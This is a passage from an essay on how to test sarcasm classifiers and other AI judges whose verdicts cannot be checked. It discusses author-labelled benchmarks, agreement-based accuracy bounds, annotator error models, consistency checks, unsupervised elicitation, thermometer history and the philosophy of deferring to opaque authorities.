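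It is harder to fix if the readers who count are ideally informed, that is, they know everything relevant about the author and her situation and reason well about it. Suppose their majority view determines whether a tweet is sarcastic. A machine could predict that view well and be right when all actual readers are wrong. But ideal readers don't exist, so nobody can poll them.

Polling actual readers can't establish what ideal readers would say, even if pollsters keep giving them more information. Suppose 60 per cent of strangers call the bus tweet sarcastic. The figure rises to 90 when they see a year of the author's complaints about the buses, then falls to 35 when they learn that she campaigned for a Sunday service and that the new timetable includes one. It rises again to 80 when they read a message she sent that morning about losing the 7.40. Each poll is accurate about readers who know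 that much, but the next fact could reverse the majority again. If the author's posts and messages are gone, the pollsters have none of this evidence to show readers.

Suppose that two machines both predicted all four of these polls correctly, but one predicts that ideal readers would call the tweet sarcastic and the other that they would call it sincere. We can't find out which machine is right by polling actual readers, so we again have a verdict that nobody can check.

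A machine's developers could reply that if it predicts readers correctly at every level of information they can test, it will probably do so at the next level too. This is reasonable, and people argue similarly whenever they trust an instrument slightly outside the range where they tested it. But the other machine's developers could make the same argument. Better-informed readers are more plausible judges of what is sarcastic, but the further we idealise them, the less we can learn about their verdict by polling real people.

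### Scores against authors' own labels

Researchers can question a text's author but not an ideal reader. *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!* (Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) compared people and machines on 1,400 English texts that had been labelled by their own authors, following the approach of *iSarcasm*. The authors had labelled 200 of them sarcastic. Five native speakers judged each text, as did the best program from a recent competition. Measured against the authors' labels, single readers had an F-score of 0.523 on the sarcastic class, the program scored 0.605, and the majority of the five readers scored 0.613. On a similar Arabic test the scores were 0.525, 0.563 and 0.665 respectively.

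These figures suggest that the program was better than a typical reader and slightly worse than five readers voting. But for the English texts, the ranking depends on the measure. The majority recognised 161 of the 200 sarcastic texts, and the program only 128. The majority also wrongly called 164 of the other texts sarcastic, and the program 95. Abu Farha and colleagues write that humans outperformed the program on both kinds of text, but by their own counts that is true only of the sarcastic ones. Overall, the program labelled 1,233 texts correctly and the majority 1,197.

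The F-score favours the majority of readers because it doesn't count texts correctly labelled as not sarcastic. Counting all correct labels is also misleading, because a program that labelled every text "not sarcastic" would have got 1,200 right. That is more than the majority of readers got, so the program would count as superhuman by this measure even though it never found any sarcasm.

The program recognised only nine sarcastic texts that the majority missed. In one, the writer claimed to find work rewarding and fulfilling. The researchers suggest that the program may have learned that cheerful wording often goes with sarcasm. A program that had learned this might well label the bus tweet sarcastic, whoever wrote it.

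Voting helped the readers, but combining the five best programs by majority vote gave a worse result than using the best program alone. The researchers infer that the programs tended to make the same mistakes, while the readers knew different things. But the readers also lacked some of the same knowledge. Of the 39 sarcastic texts that the majority missed, 14 required context about the speaker and 13 required knowledge of the world. More votes from strangers wouldn't help much with a text if none of the strangers had the missing context.

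A machine might have that context. Bamman and Smith (2015), in *Contextualized Sarcasm Detection on Twitter*, trained a simple classifier on 19,534 replies, half of which had ended in a sarcasm tag that they then removed. The classifier was right 75.4 per cent of the time from the tweet alone. Separately adding information about the tweet it replied to, the person it addressed and its author raised this to 77.3, 79.0 and 84.9 per cent respectively, and adding all three gave 85.1. The most characteristic words in an author's other tweets gave 81.2 per cent by themselves.

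As with Oprea and Magdy's models, some of this success may come from recognising the sort of person who tags tweets. The non-sarcastic examples all came from people who hadn't used the tag. The classifier also treated the word "chemistry" in an author's profile as a sign of sarcasm, which is hard to explain as mockery. Even if the whole improvement were real, it would come from better information, not better judgement. An author's friends have the same advantage over strangers, so a machine that has her history should be compared with her friends.

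The classifiers in these tests are old, and there are few published results for the newest language models on authors' own labels. Yi, Xia and Long (2025), in *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, tested GPT and Gemini models on six collections of ironic texts, including one in which the writers reported their own sarcasm. Their method prompts a model to generate background knowledge about irony, then combines several answers by voting. Across the six collections, it beat other ways of prompting the models without examples and came close to older models trained on irony datasets.

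Yi and colleagues also tested the older models across collections. Three of them scored between 0.69 and 0.78 when trained and tested on the author-labelled tweets, but only 0.43 to 0.55 when trained on those tweets and tested on tweets labelled by annotators, or the other way round. Researchers also collected the two sets of tweets differently, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole drop. Still, a high score against readers' labels is weak evidence that a model can recover what authors meant. *RAM-SD* (2026) reports that a system of several language-model agents raised the average F-score on four sarcasm collections to 77.74 out of 100, from 67.75 for GPT-4o alone, but none of the four collections uses authors' own labels.

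The closest recent comparison between people and language models concerns emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in their own social media posts. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 averaged an F-score of 0.40 against these labels. Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. The models scored higher than the similar readers because they found more of the emotions that writers reported, about half compared with 29 per cent. When they named an emotion, the models and the similar readers were both right only about 38 per cent of the time.

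*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition that used the speakers' and observers' ratings of sarcasm that Jang and Frassinelli studied. Researchers can use such data to test whether a newer model comes closer to the speaker's rating than each observer does.

Even then, a claim that a machine had beaten people would need careful checking. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined well-known tests of language understanding, including a set of ten tasks, on six of which the best systems beat the human score. It found that on almost all of these ten tasks people had answered only a small part of the test, sometimes 3 per cent, while the systems answered all of it. Some tests used the majority vote of several people as the human score, and others averaged individual scores. Human participants in one test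 earned $3.60 an hour, which may not have encouraged careful reading. The comparison by Abu Farha and colleagues avoids the first problem, because people and programs labelled the same texts, and it reports single readers and majorities separately.

The answer key can contain mistakes. Declerck and colleagues found a question asking whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. According to the accompanying passage, shower gel works perfectly well as shampoo, but the official answer is that it is bad. A system could be marked right by picking up accidental patterns in the data, while a careful human reader would be marked wrong. People who label their own tweets make mistakes too. One wrote about losing a follower after saying they were unwell, and added, "Dontcha love Twitter." The author's label was "not sarcastic", so the majority of readers and the program were both marked wrong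 for disagreeing. Abu Farha and colleagues suspect that the author mislabelled the tweet.

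## How can people test a judge whose single verdicts they cannot check?

Authors sometimes mislabel their own tweets, and nobody can ask the writers of most tweets what they meant. Xu and colleagues therefore try to compare people and machines without an answer key. They count how often annotators agree with each other and how often the machine agrees with the annotators' pooled label, such as their majority vote. From these counts they derive an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower limit on the machine's. If the machine's lower limit is above the average annotator's upper limit, the machine is more accurate than the average annotator, even though nobody knows which of its labels are right.

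### A ceiling and a floor

Two annotators who both give a tweet its oracle label agree about it, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If each is right on 80 per cent of tweets and their successes are independent, they are both right on 64 per cent. If they tend to succeed on the same tweets, the figure is higher. In either case, two equally accurate annotators who agree on only 64 per cent of tweets can each be right on at most 80 per cent.

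Xu and colleagues' first theorem extends this to K annotators. If ℓᵢ is annotator i's label and P means probability, then:

average annotator's accuracy ≤ U = √[(1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ P(ℓᵢ = ℓⱼ)]

The theorem assumes that when one annotator is right about a tweet, another is no less likely than usual to be right about it. This is plausible because some tweets are easy for everybody. The assumption could fail if commuters understood only bus tweets and football fans understood only football tweets.

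The sum also counts each annotator's agreement with herself, which is always perfect and makes the ceiling higher than it needs to be. Xu and colleagues therefore also use an approximate ceiling that leaves those terms out. Their proof doesn't cover this approximation, which works if the annotators are equally accurate but can be slightly too low if they aren't.

The second bound is about the machine. It agrees with the pooled label when both are right and when both make the same mistake. It is accurate when both are right and when it alone is right. The cases where both are right count equally towards agreement and accuracy. So the machine's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement, provided that where the pooled label is wrong, the machine is right at least as often as it repeats the mistake. If ℓ_M is the machine's label, ℓ_G the pooled label and ℓ* the oracle label, then:

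L = P(ℓ_M = ℓ_G) ≤ P(ℓ_M = ℓ*)

When there are only two labels, this assumption means that the machine must be right about at least half of the tweets that the pooled label gets wrong. Xu and colleagues give an example that meets this condition in the 2023 version of their paper. The pooled label is right 70 per cent of the time, and the machine is right about 80 per cent of the tweets that the pooled label gets right and 60 per cent of those it gets wrong. The machine is therefore right 74 per cent of the time but agrees with the pooled label only 68 per cent of the time, so its agreement understates its accuracy, as the theorem implies.

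### Coloured shapes and published benchmarks

Xu and colleagues tried the method on computer-generated pictures, where they could find the oracle labels by counting. Each picture contained 20 to 40 coloured shapes. Ten annotators had to name the most common colour in one task and the most common shape in the other, with 100 pictures for each task.

The annotators' average accuracy was 83.6 per cent on colours and 54.2 per cent on shapes. When one annotator was right, the chance that another was right rose to 85.0 per cent for colours and 58.6 per cent for shapes. The first theorem assumes such a rise. The researchers also trained a strong and a weak image-recognition model. When the majority of annotators got the shape wrong, the strong model was right 89.5 per cent of the time and the weak one 57.9 per cent. When the majority got the colour wrong, both models were always right. The strong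 model's floor was above both versions of the ceiling when there were more than four annotators for colours and more than six for shapes.

These results support the second assumption less than they seem to. The two shape percentages match 17 and 11 correct answers out of 19, so the majority was probably wrong about only about 19 pictures. More importantly, the models had learned from other generated pictures, presumably with correct labels, and not from the annotators, so they had no chance to pick up the annotators' mistakes. A sarcasm classifier often learns from labels supplied by people like its testers, so it may pick up mistakes that its testers share.

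The researchers then applied the method to two published collections of English sentences. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the task is to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. Three annotators labelled each of its 1,821 test sentences. In the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five annotators labelled each of its 10,000 test items. The models date from 2018 to 2020.

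| Model | Collection | Agreement with pooled label (floor) | Approximate ceiling | Proved ceiling | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | SST | 94.9% | 93.9% | 96.0% | below 0 |
| StructBERT | SST | 97.1% | 93.9% | 96.0% | 0.6208 |
| An early GPT-style model | SNLI | 89.9% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 0.9267 |
| SemBERT | SNLI | 91.9% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 0.9999 |

On a version of SST with five grades of sentiment, the best model agreed with the pooled label 59.1 per cent of the time. This was below the approximate ceiling of 66.0 per cent, so the method did not certify any model.

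The confidence score allows for the chance that a test sample is unrepresentative. For a sample of N items, the chance that an agreement rate is too high by more than t is at most exp(−2Nt²), and the same limit applies to the chance that it is too low by more than t. Xu and colleagues split the gap between floor and ceiling into two safety margins, one for each bound, and subtract both chances of error from 1. The scores in the table use the split that gave the best result. A simpler split gives StructBERT 0.4730 and SemBERT 0.9997. A score below 0 means the calculation guarantees nothing.

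All of these scores use the approximate ceiling. With the proved ceiling, the same formula gives SemBERT about 0.7 and StructBERT less than 0, and the other two models' floors aren't above the ceiling. SemBERT's result is therefore decent evidence if the assumptions hold, but weaker than the score of 0.9999 suggests.

The 2021 preprint and the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023 have the same main theorems and results. The later version adds the numerical example and measures of annotators' agreement beyond chance (0.60 for colours and 0.24 for shapes, where 1 is perfect). It also warns that the assumptions may fail if annotators collude. But its abstract now calls the assumptions "mild", and the text defends the second one by pointing out that even random guessing satisfies it. A machine that has learned people's mistakes, however, can do worse than random guessing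 on the tweets that people get wrong.

### Certifying a copy of the majority

Suppose half the tweets in a collection are deadpan, meaning they are sarcastic but give little sign of it, and the other half are easy to label. Many readers label the tweets independently, and each gets 40 per cent of the deadpan tweets and 90 per cent of the easy ones right. The average reader is therefore right 65 per cent of the time.

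Two readers agree about a deadpan tweet when both are right (0.4 × 0.4) or both are wrong (0.6 × 0.6), so they agree 52 per cent of the time. For an easy tweet the sum is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82 per cent. Average agreement is therefore 67 per cent. The square root of 0.67 is about 0.82, so the average reader's accuracy can be at most about 82 per cent. This ceiling is correct but rather generous, since the average reader is right 65 per cent of the time.

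Suppose a machine has learned to copy the majority perfectly. It always agrees with the pooled label, so its floor is 100 per cent, which by this method would show that it is better than the average reader. But with so many readers, the majority is practically always wrong about deadpan tweets and right about easy ones, so the machine is right only 50 per cent of the time, 15 points below the average reader.

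The ceiling's assumption holds here. When one reader is right about a tweet, the tweet is probably easy, so the chance that another reader is right rises from 65 to about 75 per cent. The floor's assumption fails because it requires the machine to be right about at least half of the tweets that the majority gets wrong, and the machine is right about none of them.

The confidence score doesn't reflect this. With 1,000 tweets it would be above 0.9999, and with more it would be even closer to 1, because it measures only the risk from a small sample. But a perfect machine would agree with the majority only about the easy tweets. Its floor would be 50 per cent, and the method wouldn't certify it.

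Testers can't discover the problem from the readers' labels alone. To check the assumption behind the floor, they have to know which tweets the majority got wrong and how the machine labelled them, which requires some oracle labels. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small number where possible. This is good advice, but a method that needs oracle labels can't entirely replace an answer key.

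The method also can't establish that oracle labels exist. Suppose annotators sort tweets by whether they feel like a Tuesday or a Thursday. They might agree fairly often, because complaints about work remind people of Tuesdays, and a machine could learn to predict the majority label. The calculation could then imply that the machine is better than the average person at detecting Tuesday tweets, even though the tweets presumably have no oracle labels.

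### Asking some of the authors

The obvious way to get oracle labels for intended sarcasm is to ask the people who wrote the tweets. Their answers help only if the writer's intention makes a tweet sarcastic, if writers report that intention correctly, and if those who reply are similar enough to those who don't.

Abu Farha and colleagues' English test, in which writers labelled their own texts, partly checks the floor's assumption. On the sarcastic texts that the majority of readers missed, the program was right well under half the time. On the 164 texts that the majority wrongly called sarcastic, the published totals imply that it was right at least 69 times, and possibly every time. Across all 203 of the majority's mistakes, it was right between 38 and 85 per cent of the time, so the test does not settle whether the assumption held.

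Testers can compare the accuracy of a machine and a majority without asking every author. If there are only two labels, the machine and the majority are both right or both wrong when they agree, and exactly one of them is right when they disagree, so any difference in accuracy comes from the disagreements. Suppose they disagree about 60 of 1,000 tweets. Testers then need to ask only the people who wrote those 60. If the machine is right about 40 of them, the majority is right about the other 20, and the machine is two percentage points more accurate overall. These are also the most relevant tweets to ask about, because the bus tweet is itself such a disagreement. But testers wouldn't learn from the 60 replies how often the machine and the majority are wrong together.

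### Estimating each annotator's errors

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses a similar problem with medical records. Several doctors may record different answers from the same patient, and nobody knows the true answer. The paper's method estimates the true answers and the doctors' error rates together.

For tweets, the calculation could start from the annotators' votes as a first guess at the true labels. It compares each annotator with that guess to estimate how often she recognises sarcasm and how often she sees it where there is none. It then revises the guess by giving more weight to the annotators who seem more reliable, re-estimates every annotator's error rates, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. Testers could include the machine as one more annotator and estimate its error rates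 in the same way.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which this method overrules a majority. In terms of sarcasm, suppose that 20 per cent of tweets are sarcastic and that three annotators use the label "sarcastic" at these rates:

| Annotator | Sarcastic tweets she calls sarcastic | Other tweets she calls sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 75% | 40% |
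| Beth | 65% | 30% |
| Cara | 90% | 20% |

Ann and Beth call a tweet sarcastic, and Cara doesn't. The joint probability that the tweet is sarcastic and gets these three verdicts is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or 0.00975. The joint probability that it isn't sarcastic and gets the same verdicts is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.0768. The first is about 11 per cent of the total, so the tweet is probably not sarcastic despite the vote of two to one. This is because most tweets aren't sarcastic, Ann and Beth often give false alarms, and Cara seldom misses sarcasm.

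Dawid and Skene's method can recover some deadpan sarcasm. Suppose every sarcastic tweet in a collection is deadpan, and 40 per cent of readers call each one sarcastic, compared with 10 per cent for each sincere tweet. A majority vote would miss every sarcastic tweet. With enough readers, the method could separate the two groups and show that most readers miss the sarcasm.

The method would fail if the collection also contained obvious sarcasm. Suppose that half the tweets are deadpan sarcasm, which 40 per cent of readers call sarcastic; a quarter are obvious sarcasm, which 90 per cent call sarcastic; and a quarter are sincere, which 10 per cent call sarcastic. The method has only two categories, and it fits the votes best by grouping the deadpan tweets with the sincere ones. It would then estimate the average reader's accuracy at 75 per cent instead of the true 65, and the majority-copying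 machine's at 100 per cent instead of the true 50.

The method goes wrong because it assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent once we know the true label. The same sarcastic tweets mislead most readers, so their mistakes are not independent. Passonneau and Carpenter note that difficult items can make annotators agree on the wrong answer. They also point out that the method can't distinguish true labels from false ones if too many annotators consistently give the wrong label. Reversing every label could explain the votes equally well, so somebody has to assume that most annotators are usually right.

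Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that every item has a true category. It can give a tweet a 50 per cent chance of being sarcastic, but it can't show that there is no fact about whether the tweet is sarcastic.

### Looking for contradictions

Testers can sometimes show that a machine has made a mistake without knowing the correct answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a forecaster that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50 per cent. To be consistent, it must also give the team at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though nobody can yet tell which.

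In general, a tester needs a rule of this form: if the questions are related in one way, their true answers must be related in another. She then looks for questions where the machine's answers break the rule.

Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Rotating the board makes no difference to a position without pawns or castling, so the program should give the same evaluation before and after. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, its evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in about 0.09 per cent of 200,000 such positions. A search designed to find these failures turned up as many as nine times more than random sampling. Letting the program search eight times as many moves still left about a sixth to a third as many failures as before.

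Language models did worse. On 10.9 per cent of questions, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to an event and its opposite added up to less than 80 per cent or more than 120 per cent. When the researchers prompted it to think about both questions together, that share fell to 2.9 per cent, but its answers to reworded questions became slightly less consistent. GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. Newer models may do much better, but the tests would work in the same way.

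Good rules are harder to find for sarcasm. Rewording a question about bananas shouldn't change the forecast, but rewording "So glad the new bus timetable is finally here" as "The new timetable has arrived, which is good" could remove the sarcasm. Some rules still seem safe. A classifier shouldn't change its label because the tester moved the tweet to a different line of the file or asked "Is this tweet sarcastic?" instead of "Is it true that this tweet is sarcastic?"

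Passing these consistency tests proves little, because a classifier that labels every tweet "not sarcastic" never contradicts itself, and neither does one that always copies the majority. Fluri and colleagues accept that a judge can make mistakes without contradicting itself. They also state that the ground truth is unknown "but it exists". That is true of chess positions, which have a definite result under perfect play, but it may not be true of a tweet that is half mockery and half sincere. If a classifier gives such a tweet contradictory labels, they can't both be right, and neither may be.

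### Finding the machine's own labels

The methods so far test the labels a machine gives. A machine might have learned to recognise something that its usual labels don't reflect, particularly if developers trained it to give the answers people would give. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to get labels from a model without using any human labels.

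Their method looks for a set of labels that make sense together according to the model. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks another item, asks the model which label is most likely given all the other labelled items, and corrects any contradictions that result. It keeps the change if the whole set scores better, and occasionally even if it doesn't, so that the search doesn't get stuck. The score is:

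U(D) = α × (how well the model predicts each label from the others) − (number of contradictions)

D is the set of labelled items and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part favours labels that follow a single pattern the model recognises. The second helps prevent trivial solutions, such as giving every item the same label.

One of their tests resembles the bus tweet, because the answer depended on a fact about the author that readers couldn't check. The model saw pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which the man was more likely to have written. Five human annotators were right on about 60 per cent of a sample of 100 test items. The model trained on its own labels was right about 80 per cent of the time, practically the same as one trained on the correct answers.

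Wen and colleagues could establish this only because the bloggers had reported their gender. The method didn't use those reports to produce labels, but the researchers needed them to score the results. The method would also produce labels for tweets whose authors never reply, but nobody could score those labels.

The labels may also follow the wrong pattern. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. Its labels matched their preference no better than chance, because nothing indicated to the model that good poems mention the sun. If "would strike most readers as sarcastic" is a more natural pattern for a model than "was meant sarcastically", it could label every tweet consistently and still miss deadpan sarcasm.

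Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how easily such mix-ups happen. They took Llama models from 2024 and tried several methods that use no labels for the task itself. When they asked whether public statements by politicians and others were true, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. When maths problems included an added character who agreed with one of the solutions, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points.

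They also tried collections in which one label was very common. When at least 99 per cent of the computer commands in the training data were safe, no method scored above 0.75 at picking out malicious ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sarcasm is also usually the less common label, but the imbalance is seldom that large.

Their last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no agreed correct answer. A good method should have been confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but all the methods were about equally confident about both. If the methods treat tweets the same way, their confidence won't help anyone tell a tweet with a hidden oracle label from one without.

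Canavan and colleagues tested a method that needs fewer resources than Wen's and that earlier work had found about as accurate. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence against Wen's method. They warn that where nobody has correct answers to compare with, such methods could fail without anyone noticing.

### Thermometers

People have trusted instruments beyond the range of their own senses. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists came to trust thermometers. They had to begin with sensation, since they had no better guide to which things were hotter. They placed some trust in the first instruments because the readings roughly agreed with sensation. People then used the instruments to correct sensation. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then move both to lukewarm water, the water feels different to each hand, but a thermometer gives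 one reading.

Scientists couldn't feel which of two slightly different thermometer readings was right. Mercury and alcohol expand differently as they warm, so thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed in between. To find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature, scientists seemed to need a thermometer they already knew to be correct. Testers of sarcasm classifiers have the same problem when they need correct labels to find out whose labels are correct.

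In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress by requiring that thermometers of the same type agree with each other even when they were built differently. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when they contained air of different densities. Developers could similarly train the same kind of classifier on several separate collections of tweets. If the classifiers disagreed about the bus tweet, at least one would be wrong. But if all the collections contained the same human mistakes, the classifiers could agree and all be wrong.

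Chang also discusses temperatures that nobody could feel and that would destroy ordinary thermometers. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. Later scientists used quite different methods, such as measuring how much platinum expanded or how much ice a hot object melted. These methods gave results closer to each other than to Wedgwood's, which turned out to be far too high.

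This is a more promising model for tweets that no reader can interpret, because its methods are unlikely to share mistakes. One classifier could use only the words of the bus tweet. Another could ignore the words and use the author's travel records to check whether the new timetable made her journey longer. A third could predict whether she would later write to the company to complain. If all three pointed to sarcasm in tweets like hers, a shared misunderstanding of the words would be unlikely to explain the agreement.

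The comparison works only if the different methods all respond to the same thing, and that thing is what people originally meant by the word. Scientists had good reason to think so about temperature, because the new methods gave results that fitted well with older ones where their ranges overlapped. But the three classifiers might agree because they all detect annoyance rather than sarcasm. The author could be annoyed about her journey, complain to the company and still be sincerely glad that the timetable had arrived for everyone else.

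## When is it reasonable to believe a verdict nobody can check?

A friend of the woman who posted the bus tweet may want to know whether she was being sarcastic before anyone has worked out whether classifiers detect sarcasm or only annoyance. He can't reach her or check the classifier's label. Most people can't check what their doctor tells them either, but it is usually reasonable for them to believe it.

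Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, explains how it can be rational to believe a verdict without being able to check it. Suppose a doctor has evidence for a diagnosis and her patient has none. If the patient has good reasons to believe that the doctor has good reasons for the diagnosis, he has good reasons to believe it too, even if he could never follow her evidence. Hardwig thinks someone who insisted on checking everything for himself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Hardwig also holds that the patient's reasons aren't evidence for the diagnosis itself, because learning that the doctor has good reasons doesn't strengthen the case for it. If people rely on each other in a chain, someone at the end must have the evidence.

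It is hard to say who that would be for the bus tweet. The classifier calculated a label from the words, and it is doubtful that a calculation has reasons. Its developers know nothing about this tweet's author, but they have evidence of how often its labels are right. The chain therefore ends with evidence about the classifier rather than the tweet. People rely on thermometers in the same way, without needing anyone to have felt the temperature. Hardwig's requirement is therefore too strict for instruments, unless we count an instrument's record of accuracy as the evidence.

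### Choosing between the readers and the machine

The friend also has to choose between rival judges, because three readers called the tweet sincere. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

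Arguments won't help the friend much. A novice who can't follow a debate may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. But the classifier gives no arguments, and the readers can say only that the tweet sounds sincere to them.

Financial interests matter more than they seem to. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The company that sells a classifier also has money at stake, and it may have published the classifier's track record itself.

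Agreement from other judges helps only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion, even if the guru is usually right. Suppose a second classifier also labels the bus tweet sarcastic. Its label adds support only if

When the first judge has called a tweet sarcastic, the second is more likely to call it sarcastic too if the tweet is sarcastic than if it is not.

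If developers trained the second classifier to copy the first, it might agree 95 per cent of the time, both when the first is right and when it is wrong. Because the two probabilities are equal, the friend learns nothing from the agreement. The same test applies to the three readers. If none of them knows about the 7.40, the second and third "sincere" add much less evidence than the first.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, and he explains how a novice can assess one without becoming an expert. In 2000, ordinary people couldn't work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer keeps making predictions that people can later confirm by looking up, they can infer that she knows something they don't. An author's reply lets people check a label in a similar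 way, so a friend who can't judge deadpan tweets himself can still count how often authors confirmed the classifier's labels.

### Should the verdict replace your own?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that once you recognise an authority, you should set aside your own opinion. On this view, which philosophers call preemptionism, the authority's belief replaces your own reasons and isn't merely added to them. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces the idea to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's thesis about pre-emption.

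Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, presents the main argument for preemptionism as one about track records. If an authority is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by always accepting its judgement. If you also give some weight to your own view, you will sometimes overrule the authority, and you will usually be wrong when you do.

This works for one reader against the classifier. Suppose sarcastic and sincere tweets are equally common, the classifier is right about 90 per cent of each kind and a reader about 70 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. If the classifier says "sarcastic" and the reader says "sincere", the chance that the tweet is sarcastic is

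(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 79 per cent.

She should believe the classifier, though with a little less confidence than its record alone would suggest.

Believing the classifier doesn't work when three independent readers all say "sincere". The 0.3 and 0.7 are then each cubed, and the chance of sarcasm falls to about 41 per cent. Somebody who always believed the most accurate single judge would be wrong in this case more often than not. Zagzebski could reply that three readers who agree are the better authority, because under these assumptions they are right about 93 per cent of the time. But that is only true because each of them judged the tweet for herself. If every reader had first replaced her judgement with the classifier's, there would be no independent judgements to combine.

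In practice the three readers are unlikely to be independent. If the second and third repeat the first, the figure stays at 79 per cent. The true figure for the bus tweet is presumably between that and the figure for independent readers.

Lange describes three common objections to preemptionism and argues that machines make each of them worse. First, an authority can miss something that you know, and a machine's impressive record may lead you to assume that it has considered your evidence. Second, people who defer to a bad authority may have set aside the reasons that would have exposed it. Lange thinks this is harder to notice with a machine because it doesn't hesitate or express doubt, though many classifiers do print a confidence score, which can be badly wrong. Third, someone who gives up her own reasons for an opaque verdict gets no new ones.

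He proposes instead that a machine's output should count as one reason among others. A user defers to the machine by default, but she should withhold or revisit her deference in four situations: when the question is outside the domain in which people have validated the machine, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, and when she has evidence that the machine plausibly didn't take into account.

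The last clause brings Lange closer to Zagzebski than his criticism suggests, since on most questions his user does what a preemptionist would do. Still, the exceptions give sensible results here. The three readers had only the words, which the classifier also had, so their impressions aren't new evidence. A regular at the bus stop who knows the author spent two years petitioning for a Sunday service has evidence the classifier lacked, and she would be right to trust it over the label.

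### Reliability without transparency

None of these people can follow how the classifier reached its label. In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a standard definition of this kind of opacity in work on computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if she doesn't know every step that bears on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to her if, given the kind of creature she is, she couldn't know them all. A classifier with billions of numerical settings may well be essentially opaque to humans, even though its developers can print out every number.

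In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque simulation. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts an older theory of Goldman's that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can have evidence that a process is reliable without following each step. Durán and Formanek named four sources of such evidence: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts. Lange cites a later paper in which Durán and Karin Jongsma make a similar case for medical AI.

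The view is plausible, because people trusted their eyes for thousands of years before anyone knew how eyes work. But a sarcasm classifier has less of this evidence than a typical simulation. Engineers who simulate a bridge know which equations the program should solve and can verify that it solves them, but nobody has equations for sarcasm. Developers can test whether irrelevant changes to a tweet alter its label, but a classifier can pass that test and still be wrong. Linguists know a good deal about irony, though not enough to say which of two identical tweets was sincere. So the case for believing the classifier depends mostly on its track record.

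### Authorities or instruments?

Some philosophers would object that the friend shouldn't treat the classifier as an authority, whatever its record. Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that some AI systems could be "artificial epistemic authorities". Mizrahi replied in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025) that large language models can't be epistemic authorities because they can't take responsibility for what they produce. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities* (2024) that AI systems can't have genuine expertise. They allow such systems at most a weak authority in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a biomedical ethics institute in Zurich.

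Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a widely accepted view that scientists who depend on colleagues' work they can't assess need to trust those colleagues, not merely rely on them, and that trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. A classifier can't answer for its verdicts, so on this view people can't trust it in this sense.

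Accountability is one reason to believe a source, but not the only one. A doctor who could lose her licence has a motive to be careful, and Hardwig allows a patient to doubt an expert who seems biased or dishonest. Nobody can hold a thermometer accountable, yet people reasonably trust it over their own skin. If the classifier had a good record on tweets like this one, the friend would have reason to believe its label even if nobody could hold it accountable. He might also want its makers to answer for mistakes, but that is mainly a question of who should be liable for them.

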